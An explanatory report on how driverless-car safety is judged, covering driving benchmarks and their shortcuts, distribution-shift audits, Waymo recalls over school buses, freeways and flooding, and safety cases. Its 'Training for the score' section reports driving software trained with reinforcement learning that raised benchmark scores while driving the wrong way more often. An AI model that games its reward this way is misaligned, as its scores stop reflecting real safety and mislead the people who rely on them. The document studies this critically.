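Few research teams have a fleet of driverless cars or the crash records that a causal model needs, so most test driving software on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of driving scenes with a scoring rule. A team can get a score within hours, before the software has driven on a road. Benchmark scores are therefore among the easiest proxies for safety to obtain, but their connection to deaths is very indirect.

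### How a benchmark scores driving software

A driving benchmark usually consists of short scenes cut from recordings of human driving. Developers train their software on some of the scenes and test it on the rest. In each test scene, the software receives the information a car would have at that moment, such as camera images, its own speed and an instruction to turn left. It returns a plan, usually a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. A program scores each plan and averages the scores.

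An open-loop test compares the software's plan with the path that the human driver took. The plan is never carried out, so if it drifts 20 centimetres to the left, the next scene still starts from the human driver's position and small errors cannot build up. An open-loop test can also give good driving a poor score. If the human overtook a parked van, a plan to wait safely behind it counts as a large error.

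In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the driving software's plan, moves the car and gives the software a new view, often ten or more times a second. Errors can build up and the software can recover from them, as on a real road. But the test is slower, and its results depend on how realistic the simulator is. Hybrid tests simulate a single plan for a few seconds and check whether the car would crash, without giving the software a new view.

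### What the main benchmarks contain

The best-known open-loop test uses nuScenes, a set of 1,000 scenes from real roads. The software plans three seconds ahead, and its main score is the average distance between the car's planned and recorded positions. A second score is the share of plans that would hit something. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of recent driving models, found that more of them had reported results on nuScenes than on any other benchmark. Papers on these models calculate the average distance in two ways, which give very different numbers. *MOVER* (2026) reports an error of 0.28 metres by one method and 0.55 metres by the other for the same plans.

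nuPlan tests only the planning software, which gets the true position of every object and a detailed map instead of camera images. *NuPlan* (2021) lists 1,500 hours of driving from four cities, but researchers usually report closed-loop results on small selections. One of these, Val14, has about 1,100 scenarios of 15 seconds each, spread over 14 types. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car, and a score out of 100 combines safety, progress, traffic rules and comfort.

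Which planner ranks higher can depend on the choice of scenarios. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compared PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, with a textbook method that samples many paths and picks the one with the lowest penalty. PDM-Closed scored higher on the Val14 scenarios with reacting traffic, 92.1 to 90.4. The textbook method scored higher on Test14-hard, 79.3 to 75.2, but researchers had built that set from scenarios that PDM-Closed handled badly.

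*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the most popular hybrid test. Its 12,146 test scenes come from the nuPlan recordings. The software plans four seconds ahead from sensor data, and a simple simulation carries out the plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it causes any other collision. D is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves it. P measures progress, T is 1 if the time to collision stays long enough, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A safe and comfortable plan with a progress score of 0.8 gets 0.92. Hitting a static object would halve that score, and leaving the drivable area would reduce it to zero.

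The second version of NAVSIM tests whether the software can recover from small errors. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes its test set, navhard, which has 450 difficult recorded scenes and 5,462 artificial ones. The software plans first from a recorded scene, then from several artificial views, which the researchers rendered in advance from positions near where the human driver ended up. The views closest to the end of the software's first plan count most, and the final score is the product of the scores from the two stages. The scoring adds rules on traffic lights and driving direction, but a violation doesn't count if the human driver committed it in the same scene.

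Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), it has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation, in towns also used to train the software. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

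*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's end-to-end dataset, which concentrates on rare events. It contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, 1,505 of them in the test set. In a trial of the selection method, software searched 6.4 million miles of driving for situations such as debris, cut-ins and construction zones, and kept 0.1% of it. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original driving.

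For each of Waymo's clips, trained raters grade three possible five-second paths out of 10. They deduct 2 points for a safety, legal or reaction-time fault and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. The software's plan gets the same grade as a rated path if it stays close enough to that path. At higher speeds, this means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds. The grade falls as the plan strays further, but never below 4.

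### The best scores in late 2026

The table compares the best published scores with those of simple planners that don't use the cameras. The best nuScenes score comes from a survey, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The best nuPlan and NAVSIM scores come from *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi. The best Bench2Drive score comes from *ROSE-Drive* (2026), and the best Waymo score comes from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). The scores for planners that don't use the cameras come from *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), *DriveMind* (2026), Cao and colleagues, and *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026).

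| Benchmark | Best published score | Planner that ignores cameras | Recorded human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (average error; lower is better) | 0.22 m | 0.35 m | 0 by definition |
| nuPlan Val14, reacting traffic (out of 100) | 94.5 | – | 80.3 |
| NAVSIM, first version (out of 100) | 95.3 | 65.6 | 94.8 |
| NAVSIM, second version, navhard (out of 100) | 57.1 | 14.1 | – |
| Bench2Drive (out of 100) | 97.7 | 48.6, on ten routes only | – |
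| Waymo's long-tail set (out of 10) | 8.14 | – | – |

Software now scores higher than the human driver on nuPlan and the first version of NAVSIM, but neither result shows that it drives more safely than a person. The human driver's nuPlan score of 80.3 comes from replaying a recording of the drive, which cannot respond when other vehicles behave differently than they did in the recording.

On NAVSIM, the human driver had no collisions and never left the road, and lost points almost entirely for slow progress. *DriveZero* reports that its best system scored 99.2 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, which implies that the system caused at least about 90 collisions over 12,146 scenes. It still scored higher overall than the human driver because it made more progress.

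### Good scores without looking at the road

A planner can score well on nuScenes without any information about the road or other traffic. Li and colleagues trained a small neural network on only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and turning instruction, and its average error was 0.35 metres. UniAD and VAD, two prominent systems that plan from camera images, had errors of 0.46 and 0.37 metres even when they also received data on the car's motion. All three had collision rates between 0.33% and 0.37%.

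In 73.9% of the nuScenes data, the car is driving straight ahead, so its current speed is a very good guide to where it will be in three seconds. Assuming that the car would keep the same speed and direction gave an error of 0.83 metres, which was lower than the errors of UniAD and VAD when they ran without motion data. When Li and colleagues blanked out VAD's cameras, it could no longer detect anything, but its plans hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, the plans became absurd.

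The standard scores also didn't count plans that crossed the edge of the road, an obvious danger. Li and colleagues added a check for this and found such plans in 2.9% of cases for the network without cameras and 1.6% for UniAD, although the two had the same collision rate.

This shortcut mostly no longer works on NAVSIM, as the gap between 65.6 and 95.3 in the table shows. But closed-loop tests can have shortcuts too. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran a blind car along ten Bench2Drive routes at a constant 5 metres per second, steering it only towards the next point on the route. It scored 48.6, close to UniAD's 53.4 and VAD's 52.4.

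Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's own controller often replaced the driving software's steering with steering towards the route. When they switched this off, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. They also found that the benchmark's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still.

Small differences in score between leading systems mean little. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) reports a 6-millimetre improvement on nuScenes, from 0.302 to 0.296 metres, with no clear change in collisions. The 0.12% collision rate in *MOVER* comes from only 18 collisions in 15,357 checks. The 95% interval would be 0.07% to 0.19% if the checks were independent, but many come from the same scenes, so the true uncertainty is larger.

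Changing the definition of a collision can reverse the ranking of two planners. In Look's tests on nuScenes, a textbook planner collided more often than UniAD's under a coarse definition (0.75% against 0.28%) but less often under a stricter one (0.14% against 0.53%). Most of the textbook planner's collisions under the coarse definition came from two scenes where the car was standing still.

### Whether one test predicts another

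Researchers have checked open-loop scores mainly by comparing them with closed-loop ones. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered published results for systems tested both ways. They compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and about 0 when they are unrelated.

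Across seven systems, the correlation between path error and the Bench2Drive driving score was −0.36. Systems with lower error tended to score higher, but the correlation was not statistically significant. UniAD had the lowest error and the second-worst driving score. Seven systems are too few to rule out a relationship, since a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.9 to 0.5.

The correlation was much higher for NAVSIM, at 0.90 across eight systems, though the interval still runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1. NAVSIM's progress measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with only 0.45 for its collision measure. SafeDrive was the best of the eight at avoiding collisions but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its low rank to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the scoring protocol they used leaves those penalties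 out, so the rank remains unexplained.

Cao and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 83 planners. Path error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop nuPlan score. Scores on their two-stage test accounted for 80% of the variation in the closed-loop score, compared with 70% for a single-stage test. This evidence is only partly independent, because the 83 planners were variants of a few designs, some of them very crude, and the two-stage and closed-loop tests both used nuPlan scenes and similar scoring rules.

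According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), planners that had learned from human driving did relatively well in the open-loop part of the nuPlan challenge, but a mostly rule-based planner had the highest closed-loop score.

None of these studies compares benchmark scores with crashes on public roads, and Cao and colleagues say they do not claim a correlation with real-world performance. Comparing companies would require a benchmark score and a crash rate for each of several fleets, but only Waymo's crash rate is available. Waymo could instead compare successive versions of its own software, but it has recently had about 11 injury crashes a month, so only a large difference between versions would show up quickly.

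### Why a benchmark score is not a risk

Even a benchmark with perfect simulation and fair scoring would not measure risk, because its mix of common and rare scenes differs from the mix on the road. Suppose half the scenes in a benchmark are rare, while on the road only 1 in 10,000 is. The table compares two invented systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Common scenes failed | 0.1% | 0.2% |
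| Rare scenes failed | 20% | 10% |
| Failures on the benchmark | 10.05% | 5.1% |
| Failures on the road | 0.102% | 0.201% |
| Deaths per billion scenes on the road | 210 | 120 |

System B scores much higher than system A on the benchmark, but A fails about half as often on the road. B handles rare scenes better, but they come up too seldom on the road to change its total much. B would fail less often than A only if more than about 1 in 100 road scenes were rare.

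The last row accounts for severity by assuming that 1 in 100,000 failures in common scenes kills someone, perhaps because most are bumps at low speed, but that 1 in 100 failures in rare scenes does. B now causes fewer deaths, although it fails more often. With these failure rates, B causes fewer deaths whenever a failure in a rare scene is more than about 100 times as likely to kill as one in a common scene. The benchmark picked B too, but only by luck, since it contains no information about severity.

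As with a causal model, an analyst would need three figures for each type of scene to estimate the death rate: its frequency on the road, the failure rate and the share of failures that are fatal. A benchmark supplies only the failure rate. Unlike importance sampling, it has no weights to correct for overrepresenting rare scenes. In the example, each common failure should count about twice and each rare one 0.0002 times. Real benchmarks seldom include the frequencies needed to calculate such weights. Xu and colleagues estimate that the rare situations in Waymo's set make up 0.03% of driving, but a low grade there means that a plan differed from the paths the raters preferred, not necessarily that it would have led to a crash.

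Benchmarks are also far too small to measure the risk of a good driver. The NAVSIM test scenes total 13.5 hours, or about 340 miles at 25 miles per hour. A system with no collisions in 340 ordinary miles could still average one every 110 miles, whereas American roads have about one police-reported crash every 530,000 miles. The scenes are harder than ordinary driving, so a perfect result would be somewhat stronger evidence than this comparison suggests. The best system had about 90 collisions, which would be roughly one every four miles, so a simulated collision in a selected scene has little in common with a crash on the road.

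Averages can also hide serious failures. A car that completes a Bench2Drive route but hits a pedestrian still scores 50 for that route. A system could reach the record score of 97.7 even if it hit a pedestrian on each of 10 routes, as long as it drove the other 210 perfectly. On Waymo's set, the lowest grade is 4, so an average of 8.14 could come from perfect plans in 69% of clips and plans graded 4 in the other 31%. In the Michigan competency test, by contrast, a car fails a skill after a single collision.

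### Why referees and developers still use benchmarks

A journal referee can ask a university team for its score on scenes that other teams have also used, under rules the team did not write, but cannot ask it to drive 275 million miles. Unlike road traffic, the scenes stay the same from one test to the next, so a developer can compare two versions of the software in exactly the same situations.

The two-stage test also takes less computation than closed-loop simulation. Cao and colleagues calculate that it needs 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop simulation, and computers can process all the scenes at once. Open-loop and hybrid tests also give nearly the same result every time, whereas a single system's score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, can vary by about 5 points between runs, according to Wang and colleagues.

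Benchmarks are especially useful for finding which part of a system is at fault. Look used HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic camera images, to compare UniAD's planner with textbook planners that received the same detections from UniAD's cameras. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best textbook planner completed the route, so UniAD had detected enough to avoid the crash and the fault was in its planner. An engineer can act on that result without knowing how often such situations occur.

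Scores can be compared only if they come from the same test. *OSWAM* (2026) reports a score of 90.3 on the second version of NAVSIM, equal to the human driver's and far above the 57.1 in the table. But it applied the new scoring rules to the easier scenes of the first version and left out the second stage, a practice that Cao and colleagues discourage.

### Training for the score

A benchmark becomes less informative once developers train software to maximise its score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark fails to penalise. They constructed 42 pairs of plans. The plans in each pair were almost identical on everything the score measures, but one went the wrong way along a lane, for 8.8 metres on average. The average scores of the wrong-way plans and the other plans differed by only 0.00002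 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training driving software to raise its benchmark score sometimes worsens behavior the score doesn't measure. Two sizes of a system called ReCogDrive gained about 4 points out of 100 after reinforcement learning with the NAVSIM score as the reward, but they drove in the wrong direction more often. Another system, NoRD, improved on both when trained for the score.

Some apparent safety gains also depend on how the simulator moves the car. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen-Drive in closed loop on 288 difficult scenes, before and after reinforcement learning. When a simulated controller steered the car along each plan, smoothing the path, training reduced the number of times the car left the road from 66 to 27. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, that number rose from 26 to 111 after training.

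Keeping a benchmark's answers secret limits how much developers can tune a system to it. Waymo publishes the raters' grades for its 479 validation clips but not for the test clips. *SWIFT* (2026) lists scores on both sets for a system called SimWAM. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 0.30 on the validation clips but by only 0.07 on the test clips, which suggests that most of the gain was specific to the validation set.

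Saturation, when the leading systems score close to the maximum, is harder to prevent. The remaining differences may then reflect chance or quirks of the scoring. Testing on new scenes can show how much of a high score was specific to the old ones. *ROSE-Drive* reports scores on routes held back from development for AutoMoT alone, the driving model underneath its record system. AutoMoT scored 97.6 on one version of Bench2Drive, 87.2 on the next version and 79.5 on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of unusual situations.

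## Testing whether safety evidence carries over to new conditions

AutoMoT scored lower on new routes because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a developer gathered evidence and the conditions in which the system will drive. Crash records have the same problem. Waymo says its 271.3 million miles come from five areas without appreciable snowfall, and its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. A reviewer in a snowy city has to decide how much of that record applies there.

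### What can change

| Kind of shift | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | A robotaxi service opens in Atlanta after years in Phoenix |
| Weather and light | Heavy rain floods a fast road |
| Road type | Cars that have driven only on city streets start using freeways |
| Traffic behaviour | Drivers cut in more often once they learn that robotaxis brake for them |
| Software version | An update changes how the car predicts other vehicles' movements |

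A new city usually brings several of these at once.

A shift can change how often the car meets each condition, or how dangerous that condition is. Suppose a car crashes twice as often in rain as in dry weather, and its owner moves it to a rainier city. If rain is no more dangerous there, statisticians call the change covariate shift, and simple arithmetic can correct for it. But if rain floods the new city's underpasses, driving in rain is riskier than it was before. This is concept shift, which miles driven in the old city cannot reveal. A software update can change the risk in every condition, so the Bayesian methods treat the new version's safety as a separate uncertainty.

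### An audit in five steps

A reviewer can check for shift as follows:

1. Describe the old and new driving in the same terms, dividing both into slices such as "freeway, wet, at night".
2. Compare frequencies. Each slice has a share p of the old miles and a share q of the expected new ones. The company's logs give p, while q has to come from traffic counts, weather records or trips with a human driver.
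3. Measure the crash rate r in each slice of the old miles, with a confidence interval.
4. Reweight those rates to the new mix of conditions.
5. Flag every slice that the new driving includes and the old miles lack, or cover too thinly to give a usable rate.

The reweighting formula is

predicted rate = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …

If a type of driving made up a share p of the old miles and will make up a share q of the new ones, each old mile of that type gets a weight of q/p. Importance sampling weights simulated runs in the same way, and Waymo uses similar arithmetic when it weights human crash rates by location.

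Unequal weights make the prediction less precise. The effective sample size describes by how much:

effective miles = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = n / (q₁²/p₁ + q₂²/p₂ + …)

where n is the number of old miles. Suppose 90% of Waymo's miles were on streets of type X and 10% on type Y, and a new city reverses this. Each X mile then counts as 0.11 of a mile and each Y mile as 9. The sum in the denominator is 0.01/0.9 + 0.81/0.1, or 8.11, so 271 million miles carry the weight of about 33 million. An average human driver would have only about 0.7 fatal involvements in 33 million miles, so even a perfect record would be almost useless as evidence about deaths in the new city.

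| Share of type Y in the new city | Effective miles |
|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 271 million |
| 30% | 188 million |
| 50% | 98 million |
| 90% | 33 million |
| 100% | 27 million |

These figures assume that the crash rate is similar on both types of street. If it isn't, both the predicted rate and its precision change. Suppose 122 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes had happened on type X streets and 61 on type Y (an invented split). The rates would be 0.50 and 2.25 per million miles, with an overall average of 0.67. For the new city, the formula predicts about 2.1 per million, three times the old average, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.6. Human drivers may crash more on type Y streets too, so the reviewer has to reweight the human baseline before comparing it with Waymo's predicted rate.

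Reweighting cannot help with snow, because p is zero and the weight q/p is undefined. The 271 million miles therefore provide no evidence about driving in snow. If 5% of the new city's driving is in snow, the old miles can predict the risk only for the other 95%. If the car crashed 20 times as often in snow, its overall crash rate would be nearly double the predicted rate. The company can keep its cars off the road when it snows, or first gather evidence in snow with a safety driver.

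### How little a new city shows at first

Atlanta is the newest area in Waymo's results. Waymo's cars had no crashes causing serious injury or worse in their first 8.6 million miles there, while human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would still have a 15% chance of having no such crashes. The record therefore only rules out a rate more than about 1.6 times the human one. It provides almost no evidence about deaths, since human drivers would have been involved in only about 0.2 fatal crashes over that distance.

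Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash to show a reduction in such crashes with one-sided 95% confidence. Its cars drove about 3 million miles there between April and June, so they would reach that distance in late 2026.

Less severe crashes provided evidence much sooner. Waymo (2026) reported statistically significant reductions in airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta after only 5.4 million miles. Injury crashes also allow a simple test of whether the older record from Waymo's other four areas carries over to Atlanta. Those areas had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which predicts 5.8 for Atlanta, and the actual number was 7. The agreement is encouraging, but seven crashes are too few to reveal a difference smaller than about a factor of two.

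### Experiments in unfamiliar places

Researchers can create a shift deliberately by leaving some conditions out of the training data. Filos and colleagues did this in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) with CARNOVEL, a benchmark that uses the CARLA simulator to test driving software on roundabouts, hills, unusual turns and busy towns absent from its training data. They also proposed training several networks and choosing a plan that scored well even on the network that gave it the lowest score. When the networks were too uncertain, the software could ask a human expert.

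The Shifts dataset (Malinin and colleagues, 2021) contains 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded on real roads by the fleet of the Russian company Yandex. Models train on scenes from Moscow in dry weather, then predict how other vehicles will move in different cities and in rain or snow. They score higher for accurate predictions and for being uncertain about the ones they get wrong. The dataset tests only prediction, so a good score doesn't show how the car would respond to the traffic around it.

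More recent tests have focused on new cities. *CityGen* (2026) notes that the standard nuScenes test uses scenes from Boston and Singapore for both training and testing, so it doesn't measure how well software performs in a city it wasn't trained on. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, a planner trained only on Boston. The last two columns give its results after it adapted to each Singapore district.

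| Location | Path error | Collisions | Path error, adapted | Collisions, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m | 0.06% |

People in Singapore drive on the left, so this is a severe shift in conditions. The path error roughly doubled. Collisions rose by a factor of 10 to 50, but a collision rate of 0.01% may represent a single collision, so those multiples are unreliable.

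A planner's performance can also drop in a new city within the same country. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) removed every Pittsburgh scene from the NAVSIM training data, about 9% of the total, and retrained three planners. The two that use sensors, DiffusionDrive and LTF, scored about 11 points out of 100 lower on Pittsburgh test scenes than versions trained with the Pittsburgh data. In the other cities the difference was less than one point, so having less training data does not explain the drop. The planner without sensors lost only 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the recorded scenes of the harder navhard test, the two sensor-based planners lost 19 and 16 points.

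An 11-point loss is far larger than the best system's half-point lead over the human driver on NAVSIM. A company about to enter a new city should therefore give little weight to a benchmark that includes scenes from cities used to train the software.

Adapting the software to a new city can recover some of the loss. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving policies from Singapore did substantially better in Boston and Pittsburgh after adapting without recordings of local human drivers. SparseDrive recovered only 10% to 36% of its lost path accuracy. Adaptation also changes the software, so the version that drives in the new city is no longer the one the developer tested in the old city.

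### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A car could instead monitor its own inputs and slow down, stop or request help when they look unlike its training data. False alarms make this hard. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those moments but raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would then be real, and stopping for every alarm would itself be dangerous.

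How unfamiliar a scene is may also be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses a more specific problem, predicting when an object detector will miss something that matters for safety. Even that would not catch every failure, because a car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. In April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed.

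Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, stopped them from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This removed a condition the cars could not yet handle from their operational design domain, which is a sensible response when the cars fail an audit for a particular set of conditions.

### Freeways and construction zones

Waymo's move onto freeways took its cars onto a new type of road. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into closed construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given priority to avoiding another freeway hazard.

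Waymo installed new software and resumed freeway driving on June 25. Between October 1 and November 9, its cars had eleven more closed-lane incidents, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None of them caused a collision. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred the cars from its freeways on November 11. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere.

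Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes in earlier disputes. That figure covers only ordinary streets, so it is not evidence of how the cars handle freeway closures. The repeated incidents also show that "freeway construction" was too broad a category, since a test with closed ramps in Phoenix would not have covered a row of cones beside an open lane in California.

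### The school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it forward while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

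In Atlanta on September 22, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) states that earlier incidents of this kind were likely, given that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

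The Austin school district used cameras on its buses to record Waymo cars illegally passing them while they were stopped. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated November 20, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five violations happened after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that software updates were in place. Waymo did not finish installing the fix until November 17, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

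The district demanded that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school. Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had done so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on December 5 and filed it on December 10. The filing covered 3,067 vehicles, all already fixed, and listed 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo's chief safety officer said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers.

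Waymo's driverless cars continued to pass school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported a total of 24 violations in Austin by mid-January 2026. Education Week (2026) reported nine in Atlanta since May 2025, but Reuters later reported six.

One violation on January 12 had a different cause from the fault in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A software fix could work as intended and still not prevent a violation like this, so an audit has to cover the remote staff as well as the car.

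In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the software fix for school bus violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the agency is keeping the total confidential and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

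The timing shows that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 24 million miles in the 12 weeks before mid-November 2025. In the first half of 2026 they drove about 101 million. Even if the fix had cut violations per mile by 75%, there would have been slightly more violations in the second period than in the first. Miles are a crude measure here, because schools close for holidays and many trips never pass a bus. Investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the fix, and what share they passed illegally.

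### What the average leaves out

None of these school bus violations appears in Waymo's crash rates, because nobody was hurt. The company's 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians is real, but it covers driving on all kinds of streets at all hours, and encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of that driving.

The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that the violations were harmless. Austin and Atlanta had counted up to 33 violations by January. Even with no collisions in 33 passes, the chance of a collision on any one pass could still be as high as 9%. The true chance is probably much lower, since there is often no child in the road, but 33 passes are too few to establish that.

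An audit of school-bus encounters could find the fault long before a crash revealed it. If a car stays stopped at 3,000 buses in a row, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than one in 1,000. A company could gather many of those encounters from its logs and replay them in simulation with each new release. The August 2025 release introduced the fault into a fleet that had already driven 100 million miles, so an audit of an earlier version would not have found it.

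### Who chooses the slices

The company can best define the slices because it has the logs, but it also has an interest in choosing ones that make its cars look good. The school-bus case shows why it helps to let others add to the list. A school district and a news report drew attention to a situation that no standard crash category includes. Police, road crews, cyclists and disabled passengers would probably suggest more situations.

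The choice of test scenes can reverse a comparison between two planners. *RoCA* (2025) gives nuScenes results for UniAD and for AD-MLP, which uses the car's own motion instead of camera images. AD-MLP had a lower collision rate than UniAD over all the test scenes (0.28% compared with 0.45%), but about three times UniAD's rate on a smaller, targeted set (1.40% compared with 0.47%).

Finer slices also contain less data. Five road types, four kinds of weather, three light levels and five levels of traffic make 300 combinations. If Waymo's Atlanta miles were spread evenly over them, each would have about 29,000 miles, in which human drivers would average 0.2 injury crashes. Almost every slice would have no injury crashes, but human drivers would usually have none over that distance either, so these records would not show that the cars are safe.

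If a reviewer tests 100 slices of the data at the 5% level and the car is equally safe in all of them, about five will still look dangerous by chance. Waymo's injury crash rate in Los Angeles, which is 41% higher than in its other areas combined, may be an example. If the risk per mile were the same in all five of its areas, differences this large among them would occur about 18% of the time. A count this high in Los Angeles alone would occur only about 2% of the time, but that figure is misleading if Los Angeles was singled out because it had the worst rate of the five.

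The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of slices. With 100 slices, a crash-free record then proves an improvement only where human drivers would have had at least 7.6 crashes, instead of 3. That standard is reasonable for a company that wants to advertise its safety in a particular slice, but it is too strict for deciding what to investigate, because a false alarm wastes some engineers' time and a missed hazard could kill someone. The reviewer can investigate any slice that looks bad, then use the next few months of driving to check whether the pattern persists. To keep the company from picking favourable slices afterwards, the company and the reviewer should agree on the list of slices before anyone sees the results, and add to it when an incident reveals a gap.

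## How regulators and other reviewers decide without enough crashes

A reviewer deciding whether to approve a driverless car may have a few million test miles, a simulated crash rate, some scenario results and a list of known faults. None of these measures the death rate, and no formula combines them. Companies and reviewers increasingly use a safety case to explain how the evidence fits together.

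### How a safety case works

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a common form of safety case with three parts: claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments, which are the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers divide it into sub-claims until evidence can support or refute each one. They also have to justify each division, usually with a "side claim" that the sub-claims together are enough to support the original claim.

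A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a crash the car was supposed to be able to avoid. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim, such as a simulator that gives the software perfect information about every pedestrian. The claim might still be true, but results from that simulator don't establish it.

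The example below is invented. Its top claim is that a car will kill or seriously injure fewer than half as many pedestrians per mile as human drivers do.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car gets into conflicts with pedestrians no more often than human drivers | Logs from 1 million test miles | The safety driver took over before some conflicts developed |
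| It hits the pedestrian in fewer than half as many of those conflicts | In 10,000 simulated conflicts, the car hit 20 pedestrians and a model of a human driver hit 50 | The simulation left out failures to detect people |
| The pedestrians it hits are no more likely to die or be seriously injured | Simulated impact speeds | Simulated pedestrians do not jump back at the last second, as real ones do |

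The proxy here is the number of simulated collisions, which is 60% lower for the car than for a human driver. The sub-claim about severity links that number to deaths and serious injuries. If each of the car's collisions were 25% more likely than a human driver's to kill or seriously injure someone, the reduction in harm would be only 50% and the top claim would fail. If each were two and a half times as likely, the car would be no safer for pedestrians than a human driver.

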